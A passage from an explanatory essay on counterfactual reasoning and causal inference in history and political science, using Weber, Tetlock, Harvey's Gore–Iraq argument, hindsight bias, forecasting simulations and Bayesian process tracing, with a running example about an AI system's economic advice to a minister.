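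An adequate cause is therefore not the same as a cause that made a large difference. Suppose the country in the devaluation case had almost run out of foreign reserves, and any competent adviser would have recommended devaluing. The shortage was then an adequate cause of the devaluation, and the AI system's recommendation mattered no more than the shots did on Meyer's account. Now suppose the reserves were healthy, but the system misread a table and recommended a devaluation that nobody else had considered, and the minister agreed. The devaluation depended on the recommendation, but Weber would call this chance causation, because nothing in the country's economy made a devaluation likely.

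Weber thought historians could say that an outcome was more or less strongly favoured but could not give a number, because they cannot repeat the Berlin of March 1848 thousands of times, as they could the throw of a die. By his standard, the 60% and 50% in the minister's story are far too precise.

### Why a single case needs an imagined second one

Fearon (1991) argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers with many cases can test a causal claim by comparing those that had the supposed cause with those that did not. If they have only one case, they must either find more real cases or argue about an imaginary one in which the cause was absent.

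Suppose the minister's country also had a good harvest and benefited from lower world interest rates in the year growth returned. An economist who credits the devaluation implies that the harvest and the lower rates would not have been enough to restore growth without it.

Comparing a country with others still relies on a counterfactual, because it assumes that the others show what would have happened in that country. Fearon notes that political scientists routinely use counterfactuals even though the method's standing is unclear. He wants them to make their counterfactual arguments openly and support them with facts and theories they can defend on other grounds.

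### What makes a good counterfactual?

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging claims about what would have happened.

1. **Clarity.** The claim must specify what changes and what follows. "If Britain had stood up to Hitler, things would have gone better" is too vague to assess. "If Britain had rejected the Munich agreement in September 1938, Germany would have invaded Czechoslovakia within a month" is clear enough.
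2. **Internal consistency.** The imagined change must be compatible with everything else in the argument. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the United States of 1890 would have been nearly as rich without railways, partly because inventors might have developed motor vehicles sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars that early would also have been able to build railways.
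3. **Minimal rewriting.** The change should disturb as few known facts as possible. For Archduke Franz Ferdinand to survive his visit to Sarajevo in 1914, his driver only had to avoid a wrong turn. For Austria-Hungary to have been a democracy by then, decades of history would have to be different.
4. **Consistency with theory.** The steps should agree with well-established theories. Standard economics says that a country can't fix its exchange rate, let money cross its borders freely and set its own interest rates all at once, so a critic can't assume that the minister could have done all three.
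5. **Consistency with statistics.** Most recessions end within a couple of years. Anyone who claims that this one would have lasted ten years without a devaluation needs a special reason.
6. **Testable implications.** The principle behind the claim should hold in other cases. Some historians think that President Kennedy would have withdrawn from Vietnam because he had stopped trusting his generals. If so, he should have overruled them elsewhere, and he did when they wanted to bomb Cuba in October 1962.

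These criteria are better at exposing bad counterfactuals than identifying true ones, because two contradictory claims can both satisfy them. They can also count against a claim that is probably true. The political scientist Jack Levy mentions the common view that the US Civil War would not have happened without slavery. Removing slavery means rewriting two centuries of American history, which is far from a minimal change, yet few historians doubt the conclusion. Requiring a minimal change to history works much better for questions about a single decision than for questions about deep causes.

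### Would President Gore have invaded Iraq?

George W. Bush became president because he won Florida by 537 votes in November 2000. In March 2003, he ordered the invasion of Iraq. Many people believe that his opponent, Al Gore, would not have invaded. They attribute the war to Bush and his neoconservative advisers, who wanted to use American power to overthrow hostile regimes. *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, a review of a book by the political scientist Frank Harvey, says that probably no one who attended academic conferences after 2003 would deny how widespread this view is.

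Harvey thinks the usual view, that the Iraq War needed neoconservatives in the White House, is wrong. If that view were right, a Gore victory would have been enough to prevent the war, so evidence that Gore would have gone to war is evidence against the view. Dalhousie University (2009), where Harvey taught, publicised an early version of this argument, and he developed it in a book and in an article, *President Al Gore and the 2003 Iraq War* (2012).

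Gore had a record of supporting force and was one of only ten Democratic senators who voted for the Gulf War in 1991. In *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011), Harvey quotes Gore's senior advisers to show that they shared his preference for working through the United Nations while threatening force. The Democratic senators Hillary Clinton and John Kerry voted to authorise force in October 2002, and Harvey sees no reasonable explanation for why they would have refused the same request from a Democratic president. Introducing a symposium on the book, the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders writes that Harvey emphasises structural factors that would have been the same under Gore. Gore, like Bush, would have faced public fear after the attacks of September 2001, intelligence reports that Iraq had banned weapons, and a dictator with a history of obstructing inspectors.

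The main objection is that Bush put Iraq on the agenda. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Democrats reacting to Bush's plans after the September 11 attacks were in a different position from a President Gore, who would have had to raise the subject himself. Clinton and Kerry voted in October 2002 because Bush had asked Congress to vote, so we can't simply assume those votes would have happened without him.

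Gore's supporters have a similar problem with their best evidence. In a September 2002 speech, Gore warned that war with Iraq would distract the country from fighting al-Qaeda, though he also called Iraq a serious threat. He was reacting to Bush's policy as a private citizen, so the speech is no better a guide to what he would have done as president than the senators' votes are.

| Criterion | "Gore would probably have invaded" | "Gore would probably not have invaded" |
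| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | Met, if "invaded" means a ground invasion by a set date and excludes air strikes | Partly met, because it leaves open how Gore would have dealt with Iraq instead |
| Internal consistency | Weak, because the Senate votes depended on Bush's request | Better, but Gore's speech also depended on Bush's policy |
| Minimal rewriting | Met, because a few hundred votes in Florida would be enough | Met, for the same reason |
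| Theory | Met by theories in which outside pressures limit any president's choices | Met by theories in which a leader's own beliefs decide when to intervene |
| Statistics | Weak, because US presidents have rarely sent ground troops to overthrow a government | Met |
| Testable implications | Partly met, because the Clinton administration, with Gore as vice-president, bombed Serbia in 1999 without UN approval | Partly met, because the same administration answered Iraqi obstruction in 1998 with four days of air strikes and no invasion |

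On these criteria, the case that Gore would not have invaded Iraq is somewhat stronger. Harvey has good evidence that Gore would have confronted Saddam Hussein over inspections, but much less that he would have sent an army to Baghdad. Harvey's argument has still impressed people who were sceptical at first. In *Author's Response to H-Diplo* (2012), he reports that the scholar Richard Ned Lebow admitted to initially scoffing at the idea. In endorsing Harvey's book, Levy concedes that some readers will not be convinced, but says that later studies of the war have to take the argument seriously.

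If Harvey is right, the invasion did not depend on who won Florida, because Gore would have been the backup, like the silent adviser. Bush would still be a cause of the war in one of the senses described earlier, because his decision produced the invasion.

### Long chains and later events

Harvey's conclusion requires several things to be true together. We can divide the path to a Gore invasion into five steps:

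1. Gore makes Iraq a priority after September 2001.
2. Congress authorises force.
3. Inspectors return to Iraq, and Gore sends troops to the region to put pressure on Saddam.
4. The inspections fail to settle whether Iraq has banned weapons.
5. Gore invades, even if the UN Security Council does not approve.

Suppose a sequence has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A historian could find every step likely and still have to conclude that the sequence probably would not have happened. For the sequence to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 87%.

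This is why a detailed story can persuade people more than it should. Each step seems to follow from the one before, and readers seldom multiply the probabilities. The other side has an easier task, because only one of the five steps has to fail. The Duck of Minerva post makes a similar point, that there were several ways to avoid the war.

The calculation is only correct if each 80% assumes that the earlier steps happened. Suppose there is an even chance that Gore was a hawk, and that each step has a 95% chance if he was and a 65% chance if he wasn't. The average for any one step is still 80%, but the chance of all five is now 44%. This is because Gore taking the first step would make it more likely that he was a hawk, which makes the later steps more likely too.

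Historians may also be overconfident about each step. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that when the political experts in his early research were 85% confident in a prediction, it came true roughly 65% or 70% of the time. If each of five steps has an 85% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 44%, but at 65% to 70% per step it falls to 12% to 17%. Tetlock's figures come from predictions about the future. Historians know far more about the past, but their knowledge is of the events that happened.

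A different event can also produce the same outcome later. Levy considers the claim that the First World War would not have happened without the assassination of Franz Ferdinand. Even if his survival had prevented war in 1914, another Balkan crisis might have started much the same war two years later. Political scientists call this a second-order counterfactual.

In the Iraq case, suppose there is a 67% chance that the five-step path fails and, if it does, a 20% chance that a later crisis leads Gore to invade. That adds 13 percentage points to the 33% chance that the path succeeds, so the chance that he invades at some point is 46%. The answer therefore depends on whether the question is about an invasion in March 2003 or one at any time during his presidency.

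The minister's decision needs a time limit for the same reason. Without the AI system's advice, the minister might have kept the exchange rate fixed in the spring, then run out of reserves and devalued in the autumn. In that case, the advice changed whether the country devalued in the spring, but not whether it devalued by the end of the year.

### The case against counterfactual history

Some historians think that asking what would have happened is a waste of time. In *What Is History?* (1961), E. H. Carr dismissed it as a parlour game that people mostly played when they disliked how things had turned out. His main example was people who regretted the Russian Revolution and kept imagining ways the Bolsheviks might have lost. Richard Evans, in *Altered Pasts* (2014), made a similar complaint about British historians who imagine that the country would have kept its empire if it had stayed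 out of the First World War. Evans also objected to long chains of imagined consequences. A writer who changes one event and then describes the next fifty years has to ignore the accidents that would have happened along the way, which makes the imaginary history more orderly than the real one.

The calculation above supports Evans's objection to long chains, but the objection is much weaker against short ones. Carr's objection about motives is also fair. Levy observes that political leaders use counterfactuals to defend their own decisions, by claiming that any other choice would have led to disaster, and to distance themselves from policies that failed. A minister who says that the economy would have collapsed without the devaluation has an obvious motive for saying so. That motive is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

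The usual reply to the sceptics is that they can't avoid counterfactuals either, because anyone who calls a decision important is saying that something would have been different without it. Tetlock gives the example of American conservatives who said that Reagan won the Cold War. Their claim implies that the Soviet Union would have lasted longer if Reagan had lost the 1980 election. Liberals who replied that the Soviet economy was collapsing anyway were making the opposite counterfactual claim.

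Weber replied in 1906 that Meyer had called questions about what might have happened idle, yet had answered one himself when he said that any accident would have started the fighting in Berlin. Weber also criticised the historian Karl Hampe for carefully comparing the possible results of a medieval battle and then adding that possibilities have no place in history.

Carr's own account of causation also relies on counterfactuals. In his best-known example, Robinson is crossing the road at a blind corner to buy cigarettes when Jones, who has been drinking and whose car has bad brakes, runs him over. Carr accepts the counterfactual that Robinson would be alive if he had not been a smoker, but says historians should ignore his smoking because it does not help to explain other accidents. This is close to Weber's distinction between adequate and chance causes.

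### Hindsight

The reply shows that historians need counterfactuals, but they could still be bad at judging them. One reason to worry is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think that it was more predictable than it was. (Outcome bias, by contrast, affects how people rate the decision itself.)

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people a description of the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told one group nothing about the outcome and told each of the other groups that a different outcome had occurred, so most of them received false information. People who were not told an outcome gave a British victory an average chance of about 34%, compared with about 57% among those told that the British had won. They gave a Gurkha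 victory about 21%, compared with about 38% among those told that the Gurkhas had won.

People were also largely unaware of the effect. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they did not know the result, and they still gave it too high a probability. Telling historians to ignore how things turned out is therefore not enough.

Tetlock saw something similar in the 1980s. None of the experts he followed expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms to go as far as they did, but afterwards both conservatives and liberals could easily explain why they had. Weber had been more optimistic about hindsight. He thought a historian with good sources could judge the likely results of Bismarck's alternatives better than Bismarck could. The historian has more information, but it includes the result, which Fischhoff's participants could not ignore.

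Hindsight bias could make people give an adviser too much or too little credit. They will be too confident that the devaluation worked if the recovery now looks like its obvious result, and they will dismiss the advice too quickly if the recovery looks bound to have happened anyway. Records from before the decision are valuable because the people who wrote them did not know the result.

### Experts and the Cuban missile crisis

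Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics judge what might have happened. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that events had nearly gone another way. For example, someone who believes that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious can already explain why the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended peacefully, and so is less likely to accept that it nearly ended in war.

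In one experiment, the researchers asked experts to judge how likely a peaceful ending had been at each stage of the crisis, and how likely a more violent ending had been. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. Some experts judged all the violent endings together. Others first divided them into more specific ones, based on details such as whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean or whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The second group gave the violent endings a higher total probability than the first group did.

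Suppose an expert gives a peaceful ending a 70% chance and all violent endings together 30%. When asked about four particular violent endings, the same expert has learned nothing new about 1962 but finds each of them easier to imagine, and gives them 15%, 12%, 10% and 8%. These add up to 45%, so the probabilities of peace and violence now total 115%.

Imagining alternatives can correct the feeling that the outcome was inevitable, and many of the experts surprised themselves when they did it. But Tetlock and Lebow found that the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking about both what happened and what did not, and trying to reconcile the answers. An investigator in the minister's case could ask one group of economists how likely the recovery was without a devaluation, and another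 how likely a continued recession was. If the two averages don't add up to 100%, the wording of the question has affected at least one of them.

### Scoring counterfactuals in worlds that can be rerun

Neither experiment could show whether anyone's counterfactual was correct, because nobody knows how the missile crisis would have gone under different conditions. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tried to get around this with a programme called FOCUS (*Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings*). IARPA says hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations. Organisers can rerun a simulation from an earlier point with one thing changed and see what happens.

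Tetlock, who took part, says the programme used the strategy game *Civilization V*. The game has some of the features that make real history hard to learn from, including complexity, chance and early events that shape later ones. Teams might have to judge, for example, whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war.

IARPA does not appear to have published overall accuracy figures for FOCUS. The closest thing to a public endorsement is in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021). It says that research in simulated worlds supports the earlier finding that top forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The paper gives no numbers, and Tetlock had worked on the programme.

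*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports on an IARPA-funded counterfactual forecasting competition. Participants worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days. Each team drew up a causal model, discussed its disagreements, and then answered 18 questions about three changes to a simulated game. The researchers compared ways of combining the members' answers. The best method included each person's earlier forecasts as well as the final one, but it improved on a simple average by only 0.0066 points. Giving more weight to people whose teammates were confident in them made the result slightly worse. The paper doesn't report the teams' overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether any of these methods did well.

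Scoblic and colleagues also tried a method for real history. They interviewed 15 experts on US-China relations, described four schools of thought and estimated how likely each school would consider five possible futures. They imagined four changes to the past and revised the estimates. If Taiwan had spent more on its defence, for example, the school most worried about China would have lowered the chance of Chinese military aggression within ten years from 39% to 32%. None of the changes made a likely future unlikely, and the researchers suggest that some famous turning points may have mattered less than people think. But they estimated the probabilities themselves from what experts had said and written. Their pilot measures how much an expert's beliefs should change, and they acknowledge that it can't show what would have happened.

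Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave AI models a similar test in *ForecastBench-Sim*, using Freeciv, a free game modelled on the *Civilization* series. The models received a report on the game at turn 60 and answered questions about later turns. In two pilots, the researchers also changed the saved game before continuing it, either by making one civilisation a republic or by giving it 500 gold, and scored the forecasts against what happened in the altered game. They report small gains for all nine models on both changes, but describe the pilots as demonstrations.

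The ordinary forecasts, with no change to the game, are more informative because there were thousands of them. The researchers scored yes-or-no questions by the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The nine models averaged 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for questions 210 turns ahead. At 210 turns, they would have done better by always answering 50%. When the models estimated quantities such as the number of cities, their average error grew almost fivefold over the same range. This fits Evans's complaint about long-range counterfactuals, although newer systems have since overtaken some of the models, including GPT-5.1 and o3.

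People have not yet shown they can do better in this game. In a pilot, ten people answered 24 questions about quantities, and their combined score was close to the score for treating every range of answers as equally likely. Lee and colleagues regard the pilot as a check that people can do the task, and ten participants are too few to compare with the models.

Freeciv has fixed rules, and the opponents in these games follow simple programs, whereas a finance minister deals with people who change their minds. Tetlock himself calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that people who get good at counterfactuals in a simulated world will also be better at them in the real one.

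## What can evidence from inside a single case show?

An investigator can't rerun events from before the minister's decision, but can search the ministry for minutes, drafts, emails and diaries, and interview the officials who were there. Political scientists use the term process tracing for testing rival explanations of one case against evidence from inside that case, much as detectives do when they have several suspects for one murder.

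Evidence helps us choose between explanations only if it is more likely under one than another. Suppose the minister ordered the devaluation a week after the AI system recommended it. The advice may have changed the minister's mind. Or the minister may have already decided to devalue, and consulted the system to have something to blame if the policy failed. The order comes after the recommendation in both cases, so the sequence of events can't show which explanation is right.

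### Four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests that evidence can set for an explanation. In the minister's case they might look like this, with "the advice changed the minister's mind" as the explanation on trial:

- A straw-in-the-wind test gives weak evidence either way. The minister asked the system several follow-up questions, which is a little more likely from someone with an open mind.
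- An explanation has to pass a hoop test to stay in the running, but passing proves little. If the advice changed the minister's mind, officials should not have drafted a devaluation order before the consultation.
- Passing a smoking gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing it does little damage. The cabinet minutes might record that the minister meant to keep the fixed rate, read the advice and changed course. Few ministers explain themselves so fully, so the lack of such a record means little.
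- A doubly decisive test strongly supports an explanation that passes and badly damages one that fails. If the minister kept a candid diary every night, the entry for the eve of the consultation should settle the matter.

David Collier and Andrew Bennett, also political scientists, later sorted the tests by whether passing is necessary for accepting an explanation, sufficient for it, both or neither. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, added that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. One of his examples comes from the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, who argued that women have high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If they do, women there should be fairly literate and long-lived. Kerala passes this test, and because very poor places seldom do, passing gives the claim considerable support.

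Failing a smoking gun test can also count against a claim, if the evidence is normally easy to find. Widespread severe undernutrition would have confirmed a claim that people in Kerala eat too little. Such undernutrition is common elsewhere in India, so Mahoney treats its comparative rarity in Kerala as serious evidence against the claim. By the same reasoning, missing minutes would weaken the minister's story much more in a government that always records why a minister changed course.

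Each test also relies on a generalisation from outside the case. The hoop test above assumes that officials don't draft orders for policies their minister hasn't chosen. Some finance ministries may keep a devaluation order ready for emergencies, and finding a draft there would hardly matter. Partly for this reason, Bennett came to regard the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" as misleading, since no piece of evidence makes an explanation certain or impossible.

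### Putting the tests on one scale

If the tests differ only in degree, a single measure can replace the four names. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, uses it to update the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

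Suppose the investigator starts with even odds between the advice having changed the minister's mind and its having been cover. Suppose also that minutes recording a change of mind are 30% likely if the advice changed the minister's mind and 2% likely if it was cover. The likelihood ratio is 30/2, or 15, so finding such minutes raises the odds to 15 to 1, a probability of about 94% that the advice changed the minister's mind.

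Now suppose the investigator reads the complete minutes and finds no such record. The chance of finding nothing was 70% if the change of mind was real and 98% if the recommendation was cover. The ratio is 70/98, about 0.71, so the probability of a real change of mind falls only to 42%.

By contrast, a devaluation order drafted before the consultation is evidence against a real change of mind. If such a draft is 5% likely given a real change of mind and 40% likely if the consultation was only cover, the likelihood ratio is 1/8 and the probability of a real change of mind drops from 50% to 11%. The table treats each piece of evidence separately, always starting from 50%.

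| Evidence | Likelihood if the advice changed the minister's mind | Likelihood if it was cover | Chance of a real change of mind if the evidence turns up | Chance if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-up questions to the system (straw in the wind) | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| No order drafted beforehand (hoop) | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Minutes recording a change of mind (smoking gun) | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
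| Diary showing an open mind the night before (doubly decisive) | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, two political scientists, draw the tests as regions of a square. One side gives the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, and the other gives its probability if the explanation is false. Along the diagonal the two probabilities are equal, so the evidence doesn't help decide whether the explanation is true. Straws in the wind lie close to the diagonal, and doubly decisive evidence lies in the corner farthest from it. The boundaries between regions are a matter of judgment. A hoop test for one explanation is also a smoking gun test for its rival. If the draft order is found, a real change of mind fails its hoop test and cover passes its smoking gun test.

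The arithmetic shows that evidence can fit an explanation and still make it less likely, if it fits a rival explanation better. A common mistake is to count any evidence that fits an explanation in its favour. Suppose the minister praises the AI system's advice at a press conference. We might give this a 50% chance if the advice really changed the minister's mind, but an 80% chance if the minister wanted cover and so was keen to mention the advice in public. The ratio is 50/80, and the praise lowers the probability of a real change of mind from 50% to 38%.

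Weak evidence can add up. Five independent clues, each with a ratio of 1.5 like the follow-up questions, have a combined ratio of about 7.6 and raise the probability from 50% to 88%. If the clues are accounts from five officials who all heard the same story from the minister, together they are little stronger than one clue, and the probability rises only to around 60%.

If the investigator finds both the minutes and the draft order, multiplying their ratios, 15 and 1/8, gives odds of 1.875 to 1, or a probability of 65%. This assumes that, under each explanation, finding one doesn't change the chance of finding the other. But a minister who wants cover and knows there is a draft in the files has more reason to stage a change of mind for the minute-taker. If knowing about the draft raises the probability of such minutes from 2% to 4% under the explanation that the minister wanted cover, the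 ratio for the minutes falls to 7.5 and the probability given both pieces of evidence falls to 48%.

### Naming the rivals

The table compares only two explanations, a change of mind and cover, but there could be others. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, insist that investigators name every serious rival explanation before they assign any probabilities. They imagine a murder in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. If A is innocent, finding the glove there was fairly likely if the killer was A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken it to frame A, but very unlikely if the killer was a stranger. "A is innocent" covers both possibilities, so investigators can't sensibly estimate how likely the glove was under that hypothesis until they separate the two.

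"The advice didn't change the minister's mind" is just as vague. The minister might have wanted cover for a decision already made, the prime minister might have told the minister to devalue, or a foreign lender might have made devaluation a condition of a loan. In all three cases, the devaluation order is likely to have been drafted before the consultation, but if a lender set the condition, there would also be letters from the lender.

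Fairfield and Charman suggest giving rival explanations equal starting probabilities when there is no good reason to favour one. They criticise Bennett for not doing this. He discussed three explanations for why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since the Second World War: deterrence, a lack of military use for them, and a taboo. He wrote that the three seemed equally plausible at first glance, yet he gave the taboo 40% instead of a third. Investigators can also repeat the calculation from several starting points, or publish only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting probabilities. Anyone who thinks of a new explanation halfway through has to start again with new probabilities.

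Equal starting probabilities are less neutral than they look, because they depend on how the investigator divides up the possibilities. If the minister's possible motives are a change of mind and cover, a change of mind starts at 50%. If the investigator splits cover into cover against the voters and cover against the party, a change of mind starts at 33%, even though there is no new evidence. Similarly, the missile crisis experts gave violent endings a higher total probability after dividing them into kinds.

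Fairfield and Charman recommend a logarithmic scale for the likelihoods, like the one used for loudness. People judge "much louder" and "barely audible" quite well, and the scale lets an investigator combine evidence by adding instead of multiplying. If we take ten times the logarithm of each ratio, the minutes contribute about +12 and the draft order about −9. The total is about +3, which is odds of a little under 2 to 1, as before.

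*Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research* (2017), the appendix to their article, applies the method to Chile's 2005 tax reform. It uses explicit probabilities in place of the named tests from Fairfield's earlier study of the reform. The authors call the exercise the first of its kind. They now consider the named tests unnecessary, because evidence always supports an explanation to some degree, so an explanation never simply passes or fails. They also warn that numbers for this sort of evidence are partly arbitrary, and expect the method to be most useful for training intuition and finding exactly where two scholars disagree.

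Humphreys and Jacobs start from a causal model of the case instead. As Fairfield and Charman describe it, the model classifies cases by what would happen with and without the supposed cause. In the devaluation example, a "beneficial" country recovers only if it devalues, a "destined" country recovers either way, a "chronic" country stays in recession either way, and an "adverse" country recovers only if it does not devalue. The minister's country devalued and recovered, so it was either beneficial, in which case the recovery needed the devaluation, or destined, in which case it did not.

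In the imaginary trial of 200 countries, the chance of "beneficial" was somewhere between 50% and 100%. Evidence from inside the case can narrow that range. Suppose export orders rose before anything else in the economy did, and that this is 80% likely in a beneficial country and 30% likely in a destined one. This evidence raises the bottom of the range from 50% (even odds) to 73% (odds of 8 to 3) and leaves the top at 100%. A larger trial could not have narrowed the range.

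Nobody can see which type a country is, so nobody can count how often exports rise first in each type. The 80% and the 30% have to come from economic theory. Fairfield and Charman raise a separate objection, that hidden types carry no information about how a cause worked and are a nuisance to anyone looking for the best explanation of one case. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the economy recovered, but less so if the aim is to assign credit or blame. Such an explanation can leave open whether the economy would have recovered anyway, and the types address that question directly.

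### Can anyone defend the numbers?

Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, made the best-known attack on this method. The method's supporters had claimed, among other things, that it forces researchers to take rival explanations seriously, guards against confirmation bias, and gives the same result whatever order the evidence is considered in. Zaks concluded that the method in its present state introduces more bias than it corrects.

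Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied with a much more favourable view. Bayes' rule requires rival explanations to exclude one another, and one dispute was about whether real explanations do, since several causes often work together. Bennett and colleagues distinguish causes from explanations. Adam and Bertrand can both have taken part in a murder, but at most one of "Adam alone", "Bertrand alone" and "Adam and Bertrand together" can be true. The minister's motives can be treated the same way, as entirely cover, entirely persuasion, or some of each.

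Zaks accepted that this was a useful clarification and then tried the method on the murder. Someone finds the victim dead in a Los Angeles neighbourhood at 8:15 in the evening. There are three pieces of evidence:

- A witness saw Adam's car nearby.
- A credit card receipt puts Bertrand in a restaurant in the San Gabriel Valley, outside the city, at 7:45.
- A voicemail from Bertrand asks the victim to drop off some papers near the scene by 7:30.

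The three explanations are that Adam acted alone, that Bertrand acted alone, and that Bertrand lured the victim to a place where Adam was waiting. Zaks gave them equal starting probabilities, chose likelihoods that seemed cautious, and arrived at a 92% chance that the two men had conspired, although nothing in the evidence showed that they knew each other.

Most of that result comes from two choices. The first was to give the explanations equal starting probabilities, which made a detailed conspiracy as likely at the outset as a man acting alone. If we start the conspiracy at 5% and divide the rest equally between the other two explanations, the same evidence raises it to only 56%. The second was Zaks's choice to make the voicemail 60% likely under the conspiracy and 5% likely if Adam acted alone. Anyone who objects to the 92% can see which assumptions to dispute, which is the benefit that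 Fairfield and Charman promised. But a reader who sees only the final figure would be badly misled about how much the police know.

The minister's 94% has the same weakness, because it depends heavily on the estimated 2% chance of finding those minutes if the advice was cover. A minister who wants cover also wants a record showing that the advice was persuasive, so 2% may be much too low. If the chance is 10%, the 94% falls to 75%, and if it is 15%, to 67%. An investigator should give more weight to evidence that the minister could not easily have arranged, such as the date on a draft that an official saved and forgot.

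Zaks also found that how likely a piece of evidence was often depended on other unknowns. For example, if Bertrand planned the murder, he could have lent someone his card to create an alibi. The rules of probability can handle this by averaging over the cases where he did and didn't plan it, but each such step needs another invented number.

Mathematically, Bennett and colleagues are right that the order of the evidence does not change the result. The calculation that gave 48% took the draft order first, which made the minutes more likely under the cover hypothesis. If we take the minutes first, they have their original ratio of 15. The chance of finding both documents under cover is 40% of 4%, or 1.6%. That is four-fifths of the 2% chance of finding the minutes at all, so once we have the minutes, the draft is 80% likely under cover instead of 40%. The draft's ratio becomes 5/80, or 1/16,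 and the odds are again 15/16.

People don't follow the mathematics this closely. An investigator who reads the minutes first may come to favor the explanation they suggest and dismiss the draft as routine paperwork. Assigning probabilities can't prevent this, since the same investigator chooses them. A second person who has not seen the minutes could help by estimating how likely the draft is under each explanation.

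### Would it have happened anyway?

All of the evidence so far concerns what happened. The earlier case of the silent adviser shows why this may not be enough. The AI system's advice changed the minister's mind, but the minister would have devalued without it, because the adviser would have recommended devaluing if the AI system had not.

To allow for this, we need three explanations instead of two: the advice changed the minister's mind and nobody else would have done so, it changed the minister's mind but the adviser would have stepped in, or it was cover. We give each a starting probability of one third. The minutes are 30% likely if the advice changed the minister's mind, whether or not the adviser would have stepped in, and 2% likely if it was cover. Finding them cuts the chance of cover from 33% to 3% and raises each of the others to 48%. The investigator is now almost sure that the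 advice changed the minister's mind but still cannot tell whether the devaluation depended on it.

The investigator needs evidence about the adviser, such as an unsent memo recommending a devaluation. If such a memo is twenty times as likely when the adviser was ready to step in as when the adviser was not, even odds between those two explanations become 20 to 1 against dependence. Evidence from inside a case can therefore bear on what would have happened by showing what people were ready to do, but the investigator still has to argue that they would have done it.

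This is harder for the economy, because there are no unsent memos to show what would have happened otherwise. An investigator might find foreign buyers who placed orders because of the lower exchange rate, factories that hired workers to fill those orders, and shops where the workers spent their wages. This would establish a path from the devaluation to the recovery. But if interest rates were falling, builders might have hired the same workers without the devaluation, and the factories' records can't rule that out.

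Some philosophers see a deeper problem, because each link in the path is itself a causal claim. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, discusses Rosa Runhardt's objection to a study of whether foreign fighters in the Second Chechen War caused local rebels to adopt tactics such as suicide bombing. The study found that schools and training camps had appeared between the fighters' arrival and the new tactics. Runhardt argued that the study had not considered what the rebels would have done without the foreigners or the camps. Finding more intermediate events doesn't solve this problem, because each one adds another causal claim to defend.

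Runhardt recommends comparing the case with similar conflicts in which no foreign fighters arrived. Wang points out that such conflicts will nearly always differ in some other way that matters. The philosopher Christopher Clarke has a related worry about process tracing. Statistical studies of civil wars assume that the same relationship between, say, oil wealth and the length of a war holds in all of them. Process tracing does not make that assumption, but Clarke complains that its supporters have not explained what they use instead.

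### Traces of a cause in its outcome

Wang offers what he calls a partial solution. Different causes may produce the same general kind of outcome, but the outcomes usually differ in details such as timing, duration or pace. An investigator can ask how those details should look if a particular cause was at work, and how they should look if it wasn't. If a government builds a new institution very quickly, for example, a small elite probably designed it, because consulting the public takes time.

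The idea builds on David Lewis's later proposal, made in 2000, that causes influence their effects. By this he meant that if the cause had happened somewhat differently, the effect would have been correspondingly different. For example, a rock that hits a bottle from another angle leaves a different pattern of broken glass.

Wang's main example is a 2007 study by the political scientist Vesla Weaver of why the US Congress passed harsh crime laws between about 1965 and 1972. Weaver's explanation was that politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up crime as a way to regain control over racial policy. One rival explanation was that they were responding to rising crime, and another that they were responding to public resentment of the civil rights movement. Wang picks out three kinds of detail that Weaver used:

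- Content: lawmakers introduced nearly 100 bills against rioting between 1965 and 1969, although property crime was growing fastest. Conservatives also amended the Safe Streets Act of 1968 so that federal money for policing went to states instead of directly to cities. This took it away from city governments, which liberals and Black officials often controlled.
- Timing: crime had been rising for nearly a decade before these politicians made it a priority, and the public showed little concern about it until 1966, after the first proposals.
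- Identity: the politicians who pushed for the laws were largely those who had defended segregation.

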